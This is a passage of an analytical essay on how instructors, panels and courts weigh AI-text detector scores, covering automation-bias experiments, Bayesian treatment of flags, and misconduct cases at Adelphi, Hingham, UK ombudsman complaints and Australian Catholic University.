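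The abstract also says that high confidence led to overreliance and reduced accuracy. The drop was 1.5 percentage points and statistically significant, but the same analysis reports a drop of 8.7 points at low confidence as nowhere near significant. That combination is odd, which is a reason for caution about both figures. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Images on which the AI had low confidence were probably also harder for people, which would make clinicians slower whatever the screen showed. The study gives some reason to think that experts are more careful when they see a low number, but little evidence that high numbers mislead them.

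### One flag, rewritten

Suppose the instructor's screen currently reads "AI: 64%". For the detector and course in the opening example, a fuller version might read:

> The detector labeled 64% of the sentences it examined as AI text. This does not mean that there is a 64% chance that AI wrote the essay. Out of 2,000 essays in courses like this one, the university estimates that AI wrote 100. The detector flags 85 of those 100 and 19 of the 1,900 that students wrote themselves, so 85 of the 104 flagged essays are AI-written. The estimate of 100 is uncertain. If AI wrote only 20 of the 2,000 essays, about 17 of 37 flags would be correct, and if it wrote 200, about 170 of 188 would be. The result does not show who used an AI, whether the AI supplied the ideas or only polished the sentences, or whether the assignment allowed it. These error rates come from essays written entirely by a person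 or entirely by AI, and may be wrong for a mixture.

The second paragraph uses the "in addition to" phrasing that helped Sirota's participants. The last paragraph reflects Karr and colleagues' point about their own experiment, that a score cannot measure how much of the thinking was the author's. Hao also advises users to read a detector's output with its performance figures in mind.

The counts are averages over all flagged essays, so a university with enough test essays could give separate counts for low, middle and high scores. The message is also much longer than "64%", so a busy instructor may skip most of it.

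No published study appears to have tested wording like this on instructors or other people who use detectors. The nearest evidence comes from Cao's laypeople and Rezaeian's clinicians, who were judging medical images. A useful test would show instructors the same essays with either the old or the new message, then compare their estimates of the probability of AI use and their decisions about what to do next. Asking which version they prefer would not be enough. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody correctly interpreted results given as percentages and almost 30% correctly interpreted results given as counts, yet people rated the two versions about equally useful.

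## How reviewers respond to a score

*Automation bias* can lead reviewers to make two kinds of error. They may act on a false flag, as when an instructor reports an honest essay because a detector scored it at 98%, or they may miss a violation because the software did not flag it. Reviewers also err in the opposite direction by dismissing correct flags.

Researchers can measure how readily people accept wrong advice by having them judge a case, showing them a machine's wrong answer, and counting how many abandon a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) traces this measure to a review by Goddard and colleagues. Other experiments compare how people perform with right and wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions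 were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that very experienced readers were less swayed by an AI's false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of brain scans as clear when working alone, but only 23% when the AI had raised false alarms on them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear with or without the AI, though each group made only 30 readings per condition. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent where experts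 did tasks like those they do at work, so some of the findings of bias may come from participants who had little reason to check the AI's output.

### Harsh marks from a machine

Teachers are closer to the people who use AI detectors in schools. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had 1,339 teachers in Greece each review one student exercise that already carried a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an algorithm had. The table shows the average gap between the teachers' own marks and the fair mark.

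| Suggested mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| 3 points too lenient | 1.94 | 1.82 |

For harsh marks, the paper reports a 22% larger gap under the AI label. That figure comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics and puts the difference at 0.30 points. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. Either way, the label explains only a small part of the remaining error, since teachers were still 1.39 points off when correcting a colleague. No group marked the work without a suggested mark, so it is unclear how much of that error came from the suggestion.

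For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so the effect could be as large as the one for harsh marks.

It is also unclear why the teachers let harsh AI marks stand. Goulas and colleagues argue that strictness made the algorithm look competent, and attribute over half of the effect to how teachers rated its ability and responsibility. But they also report that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after marking, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". An institution therefore can't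 assume that reviewers who say they are sceptical of AI will check its output carefully.

### Confident accusations

People behaved quite differently when the machine accused somebody of lying. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 373 people recruited online. Each read ten statements about events such as a car accident or an operation, half of them lies. Each statement came with a score from a supposed AI lie detector, ranging from −50 (very confident it was a lie) to 50 (very confident it was true). The researchers had made up the scores so that the detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. Participants then gave their own judgement on the same scale.

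Participants' answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the detector's score when it indicated a lie, and 5 points closer to "lie" when it indicated the truth. They departed most from the scores that most strongly indicated a lie. The more accurate detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, and participants who saw its scores achieved 0.76, so they would have done better to copy it. With the less accurate detector, the area rose from 0.54 to 0.57, which could easily be chance.

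The scale may explain part of the reaction to confidence. A participant who ignored the detector and always answered 10 would be 15 points away from a score of −5 and 55 points away from a score of −45. The drop in area under the curve from 0.90 to 0.76 doesn't have this problem, because that measure depends only on the order of the answers.

The response to confident accusations seemed to depend on how accurate the detector was, but this interaction was no longer statistically significant when the researchers restored the 120 people they had excluded, nearly all for failing attention checks. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and their answers had no consequences for the people who wrote the statements.

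### Why the two experiments differ

The two experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest because they made different comparisons. The Greek experiment compared how teachers responded to the same suggested mark when it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a colleague. The lie-detection experiment had no human adviser, and its participants might have rejected a colleague's confident accusation just as often. Participants in both experiments also leaned toward leniency. Under either label, the teachers came closer to the fair mark when the suggestion was too harsh than when it was too lenient.

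Reluctance to accuse somebody probably explains some of what remains. Giving a student a 5 instead of an 8 hurts the student without accusing them of dishonesty, but agreeing with a lie detector that somebody lied is an accusation. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, in which people were less willing to accuse others without an AI's support. Those who had chosen to see the AI's prediction followed its accusations more often than those who were shown it automatically. An instructor who pastes a suspicious essay into a detector has also chosen to see a prediction, and may be more ready to believe a high score than a colleague who is shown a score for every essay.

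Participants who rated their own skill at detecting lies more highly also moved further from the detector's scores (a correlation of 0.34). Untrained people detect lies about as well as chance, but participants on average rated themselves slightly above the detector, even when it was right 89% of the time.

The tasks also differed in how much a reviewer could check. The teachers could work out the fair mark from the checklist, so leaving a 5 unchanged meant overlooking that evidence. A written account of a car accident offers little to verify. An essay with no drafts or version history is more like the account, so an instructor or misconduct panel can more easily rely on a general attitude toward AI or students.

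### When correcting takes effort

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites an experiment with 2,784 people as evidence of automation bias. According to the report, participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes the experiment, reports more mixed results on the effect of effort.

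Participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures than the other group, whether the figures were wrong or right. Its overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, but there was no difference in a model that controlled for other factors.

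Extra effort therefore made people accept more of what they were shown, whether or not it was correct. A form that requires instructors to write a justification for dismissing a flag, but lets them uphold one with a click, biases them towards upholding flags.

Participants caught 82% of the figures with a spelling mistake or wrong digits, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in their instructions. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they overlooked fewer errors, though fewer than half of the participants answered the survey on attitudes. The Greek teachers' scepticism did not help them in the same way, so choosing sceptical reviewers is not a reliable safeguard.

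### Rare targets and repeated false alarms

Reviewers who seldom see a real target become more likely to miss one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, in effect raising a personal threshold, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The analysis found no significant difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. The average effect was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies reported bigger effects,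 so publication bias may have inflated it.

A reviewer should demand more evidence when targets are rare, but one who gets used to answering "nothing here" may forget how much harm a miss can do. The reviewer's misses also add to the software's. If a monitor flags 90% of real incidents and the reviewer, whether a person or an AI model, dismisses 30% of those, the institution catches only 63% of all real incidents.

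Reviewers can miss more when software tells them a case is clear. In four experiments, Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, had 152 volunteers search mammograms, 10% of which contained a simulated cancer, using yes-or-no messages from software. The volunteers relied too heavily on the messages and made errors when the software was wrong. They missed fewer cancers when the software displayed a definite alert on suspicious images and nothing on the rest, instead of labelling the rest as clear. Similarly, reviewers may be less likely to take a second look at an essay if a detector labels it "Human" than if it displays nothing. In laboratory work reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling readers about the software's drawbacks beforehand reduced their over-reliance and kept the benefits.

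Repeated false alarms should push reviewers the other way, toward dismissing flags. Axelsson expected this *alarm fatigue* in security officers, but the experiments here offer only indirect and conflicting evidence for it. Participants in the lie-detection study moved 22 points away from the less accurate detector's accusations, compared with 17 points for the more accurate one. But when Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions wrong for half of their participants, those participants handled the next seven no differently from the rest. In the mammogram experiments, people relied too much on the alerts even though 90 of every 110 were false.

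These sessions were short and included only a few wrong suggestions, so they are weak evidence of how reviewers respond to months of false alarms. Fatigue may also explain only part of why reviewers dismiss alarms. If 2% of alarms are real, a reviewer who dismisses all of them is right 98% of the time but misses every real case. Telling that reviewer to trust the software more would be bad advice for most alarms. Raising the share of alarms that are real would give the reviewer a better reason to investigate them.

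Another remedy, used in airports, is to insert known targets. Software projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and immediately notifies the screener that the weapon was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried a laboratory version in which people searched for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 known targets with feedback to 250 ordinary displays helped people find more of the rare targets, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. When people had to search for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the known targets. A platform or AI company could add known violations to its reviewers' queue, but examples of old tricks may not help reviewers notice new ones. Other remedies have done worse. Showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at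 did not reduce the low-prevalence effect, and forcing them to wait before answering did not eliminate it.

### Judging before seeing the score

A reviewer can form a judgement before seeing the software's output. In mammography, standard practice with such software is to read the image unaided, then switch the software on and look again. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites research suggesting that over-reliance is stronger when the software's marks are visible from the start. An instructor could similarly read the essay and write down any concerns before opening the detector's report.

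The score can still influence reviewers who see it after making their own judgement. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists who rated mammograms before seeing an AI's output. Some then changed their rating, sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. Others changed only how confident they were, mostly because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. An instructor who becomes more confident about an essay because they trust the AI more than themselves has not found new evidence in the essay.

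People who have made up their minds may also be too slow to change them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed data on human decisions with and without AI advice. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases where it disagreed and was wrong. They rejected most of the bad advice largely because they tended to reject advice in general.

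Software can also withhold its output when its confidence is low, much like the reject option for doubtful scores. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, apparently because clinicians can mistake a missing output for a negative result.

### Combining independent judgements

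Berger and colleagues propose that the reviewer not see the AI's answer. The reviewer and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

Suppose each person is right with probability $p$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and all their errors are independent. The final answer is right with probability

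$$\underbrace{pa}_{\text{both right}} + \underbrace{p(1-a)\,p}_{\text{AI wrong, second person right}} + \underbrace{(1-p)a\,p}_{\text{first person wrong, second person right}}.$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $a = 0.8$, this gives 83%, better than the person or the AI alone. If the person instead received the AI's answer as advice, and accepted and resisted it at the rates above, the result would be about 75%.

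In practice, AI and human errors are correlated, because cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too. In the data, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. At these rates, the 83% in the example falls to about 80%.

The researchers simulated the procedure on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and false headlines. It was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, but it required a second person to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases. When the tie-breaker was weak, the procedure was less accurate than AI advice, so an institution should keep its best reviewers for the disagreements.

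The procedure improved average accuracy but has a drawback for institutions that fear false accusations. It was 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, which was 77% of cases, but 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It caught more real targets than advice did in every dataset, but cleared more innocent items in only half of them. A university that considers a false accusation much worse than a miss could drop the case whenever the reader and the detector disagree, instead of asking for a tie-break. It would then catch fewer violations but make fewer false findings.

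Independent judgements also help only if people have some skill at the task. In one dataset on fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. The formula gives 70% for the two combined, far below the AI alone. A university would therefore need to test how well its instructors recognize AI text unaided before counting their opinion as a second vote.

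### Explanations

A detector could also provide an explanation with its score, so that the reviewer can check the reasoning. In an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), 162 people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

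| Group | Accepted the answer | Judged correctly | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who read the explanations and those who did not. But the people who read them accepted far more than the 70% of answers that were right, and they caught significantly fewer of the wrong ones. They were just as confident as the others. Accepting more answers did little harm to their overall accuracy because most answers were right. Accepting a detector's flags as readily would do much more harm if most of the flags were false.

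The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, so explanations that give both sides might do better. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the result. Still, of the two quicker displays, only the paragraphs let people check the answer instead of just accepting the AI's conclusion. An instructor reviewing a flagged essay could similarly check the student's drafts and version history. A fluent explanation of why the prose resembles AI writing might persuade the instructor even when the flag is false.

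## Schools and universities: from flag to misconduct finding

A detector usually runs once on an essay, but the instructor, the integrity officer or panel, and whoever hears the appeal may all see its score. They may also treat a colleague's reaction to the score as new evidence. Some universities hold a *viva*, an oral examination on the essay, before deciding. A student who loses the internal appeal can complain to an ombudsman or go to court.

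### What the court decided about Adelphi

According to the judgment of the Supreme Court, Nassau County, Professor Micah Oelze gave Orion Newby's essay a zero on November 17, 2024, before Newby had a chance to discuss it with him. Oelze met Newby on November 20 and filed the violation report the same day. Newby is autistic, and a tutor from Adelphi's support programme for students with autism and similar conditions had helped him with the essay. Oelze knew Newby was in the programme. The tutoring might explain why the essay seemed too advanced for a first-year student.

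Newby and Oelze give different accounts of the meeting. Newby says he answered no when Oelze asked whether he had used Grammarly to write the essay. Oelze reported that Newby denied using AI but said he had used Grammarly. Both accounts could be accurate, depending on which Grammarly features Newby used, but the judgment contains no record of anyone trying to find out.

New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline. They ask only whether the university had a rational basis for its decision and substantially followed its own rules, so the judge, Randy Sue Marber, did not have to decide who wrote the essay. She found that Adelphi had failed both tests.

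In her view, Oelze's email to Newby undermined the accusation on which both the finding and the failed appeal rested. Adelphi's conduct code also entitled Newby to an advisor of his choice, but he did not get one. The code required a meaningful opportunity to be heard, but the integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, had not considered the two detector results in Newby's favour. LaCombe also ruled on the appeal against his own finding, which left Newby without a real appeal. She rejected Adelphi's argument that only its separate academic integrity code applied.

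The email is the weakest of these grounds. In the passages the court quotes, Oelze expressed surprise at the procedure and encouraged Newby to contest the case, but did not withdraw the accusation. The faults in the appeal don't depend on how the email is read.

The court did not rule on whether Turnitin is accurate, whether universities may use detectors, or how much weight the contrary results from other detectors deserved. Adelphi had called Turnitin "reliable, accurate and an important tool" in its court papers, Newsday reports. Suppose a second detector catches 85% of AI essays and flags 1% of human ones. A human essay is then almost seven times as likely as an AI essay to get a clean result (99% versus 15%), so if the two detectors' errors were independent, a clean result would cut the odds of AI use by the same factor. The detectors that Newby's parents used may be much worse than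 that, and any family can keep trying detectors until one gives a clean result. LaCombe might have had good reasons to discount the results, but he had to consider them before doing so.

### A flag that led to other evidence

A Massachusetts high school won the first round of a lawsuit that also began with a Turnitin flag. Two students at Hingham High School submitted a documentary script about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, and Turnitin flagged parts of it as AI-generated. According to *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Levenson, 2024), their teacher, Susan Petrie, then opened the revision history and found large blocks of pasted text. One of the students had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while others in the class had spent seven to nine hours on theirs. At least two footnotes cited books that don't exist, one by a "Jane Doe". The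 school said the student then admitted pasting in text from Grammarly and described the prompt he had used.

Petrie also ran the script through two more programs, which the judge calls AI detection tools. The ruling elsewhere describes one of them, Draft Back, as a browser extension that captures students' work as they write. Draft Back may therefore have repeated what the revision history showed, without adding a second detector's result.

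A revision history can also mislead, because a student who drafts an essay in one program and pastes it into another leaves much the same trace as one who pastes in AI text. Drafting elsewhere was harder to offer as an explanation in Hingham, where the English department's written rules told students to work in the assigned document and not paste in blocks of text. The student testified that he thought the lesson on AI applied only to English class.

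The school gave the Hingham student zeros on two of a project's six parts and a Saturday detention. His parents sued, arguing that the school had not explained its AI rules, reached its conclusion unfairly and punished him too harshly. In November 2024, the judge refused to order the school to undo the penalties while the case continued, and found that officials could reasonably conclude that he had cheated. The ruling was preliminary, and the family's lawyer said the case would go on (Meyer, 2024, *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*).

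Petrie used the Turnitin flag to decide where to look, but the invented books, the pasted text and the admission were eventually enough to support the case on their own. Without the detector's report, the Adelphi file would have contained only a professor's impression of the essay and a disputed remark about Grammarly.

Universities can also win in court without a detector. Steptoe's *AI and plagiarism in higher education*, a law firm's guide, describes *Yang v. Neprash*, in which the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student for using AI in an exam. A professor had noticed that the answers did not match the student's earlier style and contained ideas that the class had not covered. A federal court dismissed the student's lawsuit in October 2025 because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal. The court judged the procedure,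 so its decision does not show that he used AI.

### Six complaints to the ombudsman

The student ombudsman, the OIA, published summaries of six AI-related complaints on July 15, 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025).

| Student | What the university relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student with autism | A detector report and a comparison with earlier essays | Upheld; the university later cleared the student |
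| International student | A viva held after a Turnitin flag | Upheld |
| International student | A Turnitin flag, a viva and a panel hearing | Partly upheld |
| Postgraduate | A Turnitin flag and faulty references | Settled; the university offered to reconsider |
| Student with a dissertation | An admission in the viva, draft notes and written answers | Rejected |
| MBA student complaining about feedback | The marker's account of how they had marked | Rejected |

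In the autism case, the OIA accepted that the panel had engaged with the essay itself as well as the detector's report. But the panel had not properly considered the student's notes and planning, and had compared the essay with earlier work without showing the student all of that evidence. The student also pointed out that the university had accepted another essay flagged by the software as their own work. That should have made the new flag much weaker evidence. If a detector flags half of a student's honest essays, a flag on that student's work has a likelihood ratio of at most 2, however good the detector is on average.

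The university judged the next student in the table on the viva alone. The OIA found that the university had shared none of its evidence beforehand and had asked about the subject but not about how the student had worked. The student said they had forgotten parts of the essay because so much time had passed.

In the partly upheld case, the panel recorded that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the viva transcript and found no such admission. The student had said they used Google to look up synonyms because English was not their first language. The panel's finding that the student had colluded with another person stood because the evidence for it was sound.

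The settled case involved references that the university considered fake. The student blamed poor record-keeping and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it found this unpersuasive, though the university may still have been right.

The OIA rejected two of the complaints. The dissertation student had told the examiners about using AI but had not declared it on the submission form. The OIA found that the university had considered an appropriate range of evidence and followed its procedures. The MBA student had run the marker's feedback through a detector, which labeled part of it as AI-generated. The university replied that such tools were not conclusive, and the OIA agreed that the marker's own account deserved more weight. A university that calls detectors inconclusive when they flag its staff will find it hard to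 defend a finding against a student based on the same kind of evidence.

These cases can't show how often universities get it wrong, because the OIA says it sees only a small number of complaints about AI, and it chose which ones to summarize. *Catching the wrong students*, Aformeziem's blog post calling for British universities to suspend detectors as primary evidence, counts four summarized complaints, three of which were decided wholly or partly in the student's favour. The full set of six includes two complaints that failed.

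The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university and tells it to give students all relevant evidence, including detector reports. It recommends asking for notes and drafts, and considering how long ago the student did the work. The university must then decide whether misconduct is more likely than not (the balance of probability) and give its reasons.

### Six thousand referrals in Australia

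Australian Catholic University (ACU) registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents that Bergin describes. The total includes misconduct of every kind, although the article's summary gives the impression that a detector made all 6,000 accusations. Nobody appears to have published how many cases began with Turnitin or depended on it.

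ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of referrals and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI. Her proportions are hard to reconcile with the internal documents. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. Even if all 600 were confirmed as breaches, the total would be only about 1,200, since they would be half of it. Dismissals would account for another 1,500 referrals, which leaves about 3,300 unexplained. Either the documents overstate the AI cases, as Broadley suggests, or many AI referrals ended in a warning, a finding about something else or no decision.

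Broadley said ACU immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI score was the only evidence, but Bergin reports that emails and other documents indicate ACU regularly relied on the score alone. A paramedic student with a score of 84% asked for further evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* says that staff should not use the detector's score as the sole evidence for an allegation and must include additional evidence in every referral. In any score-only case that the university dismissed, staff had already broken this rule and the student had already faced an accusation. ACU's *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025) announced a trial of switching off the detector, which began on March 17, 2025. That September, students were still complaining on social media about accusations.

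### Counting the score twice

The University of Melbourne and many other universities have the same rule as ACU. It prevents an instructor from sending a panel a percentage score with no other evidence. But it doesn't specify how strong the other evidence has to be, or whether that evidence may depend on the score.

Schnell's detector has a likelihood ratio of 19, so in a course where AI wrote 5% of the essays, a flag raises the probability that AI wrote an essay from 5% to 50%. If a panel hears that the instructor "already had strong grounds for suspicion", treats this as a 50% chance of guilt, and then counts the same score as further evidence, it multiplies the odds by 19 again and reaches 95%, although it has learned nothing new. At Adelphi, LaCombe wrote that a group of faculty had found that Oelze's evidence met the university's standards. If they reviewed only the report, their agreement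 added little to the score and impressions it already contained.

The proper calculation asks how much more probable the extra evidence $E$ is for a real target than for an innocent essay *that the detector has also flagged*:

$$\frac{P(T \mid F,E)}{P(I \mid F,E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(I)} \times \frac{P(F \mid T)}{P(F \mid I)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T,F)}{P(E \mid I,F)}.$$

Finding stock phrases in a flagged essay adds little evidence if the detector responds to the same phrases. Suppose they appear in 90% of AI essays and 10% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. They might still appear in 75% of the human essays that the detector wrongly flags, which would reduce the ratio to 1.2. An instructor who thinks a flagged essay is 50% likely to be AI-written should then raise that estimate to 55% after finding stock phrases, not to 90%.

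In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) criticize this kind of confirmation, arguing that staff who have seen a flag look for signs of AI and ignore signs of human authorship. A long checklist makes this easier. ACU's guidance lists fabricated references and quotes, which are rare in honest work. It also lists factual errors, off-topic or repetitive material, short editing times and an absence of typing errors. If each of these four signs appeared independently in a fifth of honest essays, 59% of honest essays would show at least one. An instructor could then satisfy the sole-evidence rule for most honest essays without learning much about the student.

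Agreement between detectors can be evidence, although Bassett and colleagues also dismiss it as no better than agreement between phrenologists. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million web pages known to be human-written. Both flagged 5,278 pages, against 5,422 expected if their errors were independent, so on pages like these a second flag would be additional evidence. But the study left out a third detector because its results on AI text were not independent of the others', and including it would have counted the same evidence twice. Detectors' errors also overlapped heavily on the TOEFL essays, so a university would have to measure the overlap on its own students' work before counting a second flag as additional evidence.

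A viva can provide strong evidence if the university runs it well. Suppose 60% of students who used AI struggle to explain their essay, but only 15% of honest students do. A poor performance then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that the student used AI from 50% to 80%. If the university waits two months and 40% of honest students struggle, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability rises to just 60%. Weak writers may be more likely both to be falsely flagged and to do badly in a viva, which would lower the ratio further. An examiner who knows the score may also be slow to question it, as the Greek teachers were with harsh marks from an algorithm.

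Confessions also vary in how much they prove. Bassett and colleagues are right that a student under pressure may confess falsely, and that a confession doesn't prove that the detector works. But the panel has to decide what the student did, not whether the detector works. A student who describes the prompt, as the one in Hingham did, gives details that others can check.

Drafts help an honest student show that they did the work, but missing drafts should carry less weight as evidence against a student. Bassett and colleagues note that students may not have known they had to keep drafts, and that some AI agents can now write and revise a document step by step, leaving a history that looks human. Fabricated references are simpler to handle, because submitting them is misconduct whether the student or an AI invented them.

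### Judging one person by statistics

Bassett and colleagues conclude that no detector score, even combined with style markers, a change in style or missing drafts, can show that misconduct is "more likely than not". Their own example contradicts this on the question of who wrote the text. The detector in it catches 90% of AI papers and flags 1% of human ones, so most flags are correct if AI wrote more than about 1.1% of papers. Bassett and colleagues argue that nobody knows this share, but a university can often estimate it well enough to tell whether it is above 1%. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do) cites a 2026 survey in which 12% of British undergraduates said they had put AI text directly into their submissions, though this is a share of students, not of essays.

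Misconduct is harder to establish than AI use. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) notes that a high score may come from AI use that the student disclosed. Even so, in some courses the score alone could probably meet a 50% standard of proof. Anyone who still objects to a finding based only on the score has to argue that it is the wrong kind of evidence, and philosophers of law have looked for such an argument for decades.

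In an example by L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid to get in. There are no tickets and no witnesses. The organizers sue one spectator, picked at random, who is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in. Most people think the organizers should lose. If they could win on this evidence, they could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) analyses a spring 2026 course at Brown University in which 86 students took a midterm at home and averaged 96 out of 100. The professor, Roberto Serrano, then announced a supervised final. Eighteen students dropped the course, nine skipped the final, and the remaining 59 averaged about 49. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm. If exactly 50 of the 86 had, a student picked at random would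 be 58% likely to have cheated, and a panel that applied "more likely than not" mechanically could find against all 86, including 36 innocent students.

A harder final or more anxiety would lower scores, but better students should still tend to do better on both exams. Topaz and Bahl estimated that the correlation between a student's two scores should then be about 0.4 to 0.7, but it was 0.06. They also shuffled the final scores among the students many times and found that the real correlation was no stronger than chance would produce, although this test would have detected a correlation of the expected strength more than 90% of the time. Either AI use or a final that tested quite different skills could have broken the link between the exams. It is impossible to tell from the scores which of these happened, or whether any particular student cheated.

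Some papers did contain evidence about individuals. Many proved one result by the same convoluted argument, which ChatGPT also produced when Serrano gave it the question. He had announced beforehand that he would void the midterm for everyone if the grades on the two exams did not roughly match, and he did so. This meant he did not have to decide who had cheated, but honest students lost their midterm grades.

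Philosophers disagree about what the evidence in the rodeo case lacks. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that evidence must have a suitable causal connection to what the accused person did. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher focus on *sensitivity*, which means that the evidence would probably have been different if the accused were innocent. The number of unpaid seats fails both tests because it would be almost the same whether or not this spectator had paid. Eyewitness testimony usually passes both, even when the witness is wrong 20% of the time. Critics answer that a court that prefers a fallible witness to better statistics will convict more innocent people.

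A detector score falls between a witness's testimony and a count of unpaid seats. It is closer to testimony in that it comes from the student's own essay and, for most students, would probably have been low if they had written the essay themselves. But for a student whose honest prose resembles AI text, the score would have been high either way. A university could try to tell which kind of student it is dealing with by following Garland's suggestion to build a profile of each student's writing from several submissions. Scores on essays that the same student wrote under supervision would help most. A high score on the disputed essay is much stronger evidence if those scores are consistently low, and almost worthless as evidence if they are high.

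### Switching the detector off, or keeping it

Several universities have decided to stop using AI detection scores. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites unreliability, bias against students whose first language is not English, and cost. In the university's own tests, the software labeled human text as 100% AI-generated more than once, but Waterloo doesn't say how many texts it tested, so it gives no error rate. Nozulela's *UCT drops use of AI detection software* (2025) reports that the University of Cape Town stopped using AI detectors in October 2025. Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) announced the same step from January 2026, to foster trust and make assessments more secure. Curtin kept its misconduct procedures and Turnitin's ordinary plagiarism check.

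Scale is a good argument for this policy. Vanderbilt calculated that a 1% false-positive rate on the 75,000 papers it had checked in a year would mean about 750 false flags, according to Do. That assumes students wrote every paper without AI, but if AI had written 10% of them, there would still be 675 false flags. Somebody would have to look at them all, even if instructors dismissed every one.

The University of Melbourne still uses the detector as one input. It says a high score does not automatically lead to an allegation, contrary to what critics assume. Staff must find other evidence before making an allegation. They may talk to the student, but may not make an accusation in that conversation. The university also advises them to use the tool only on texts of more than 300 words and to be careful with formulaic writing. Some of the other evidence it suggests, such as false references,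 unusual file metadata or a leftover "regenerate text" prompt, is largely independent of the score, but language that seems untypical of the course is much less independent.

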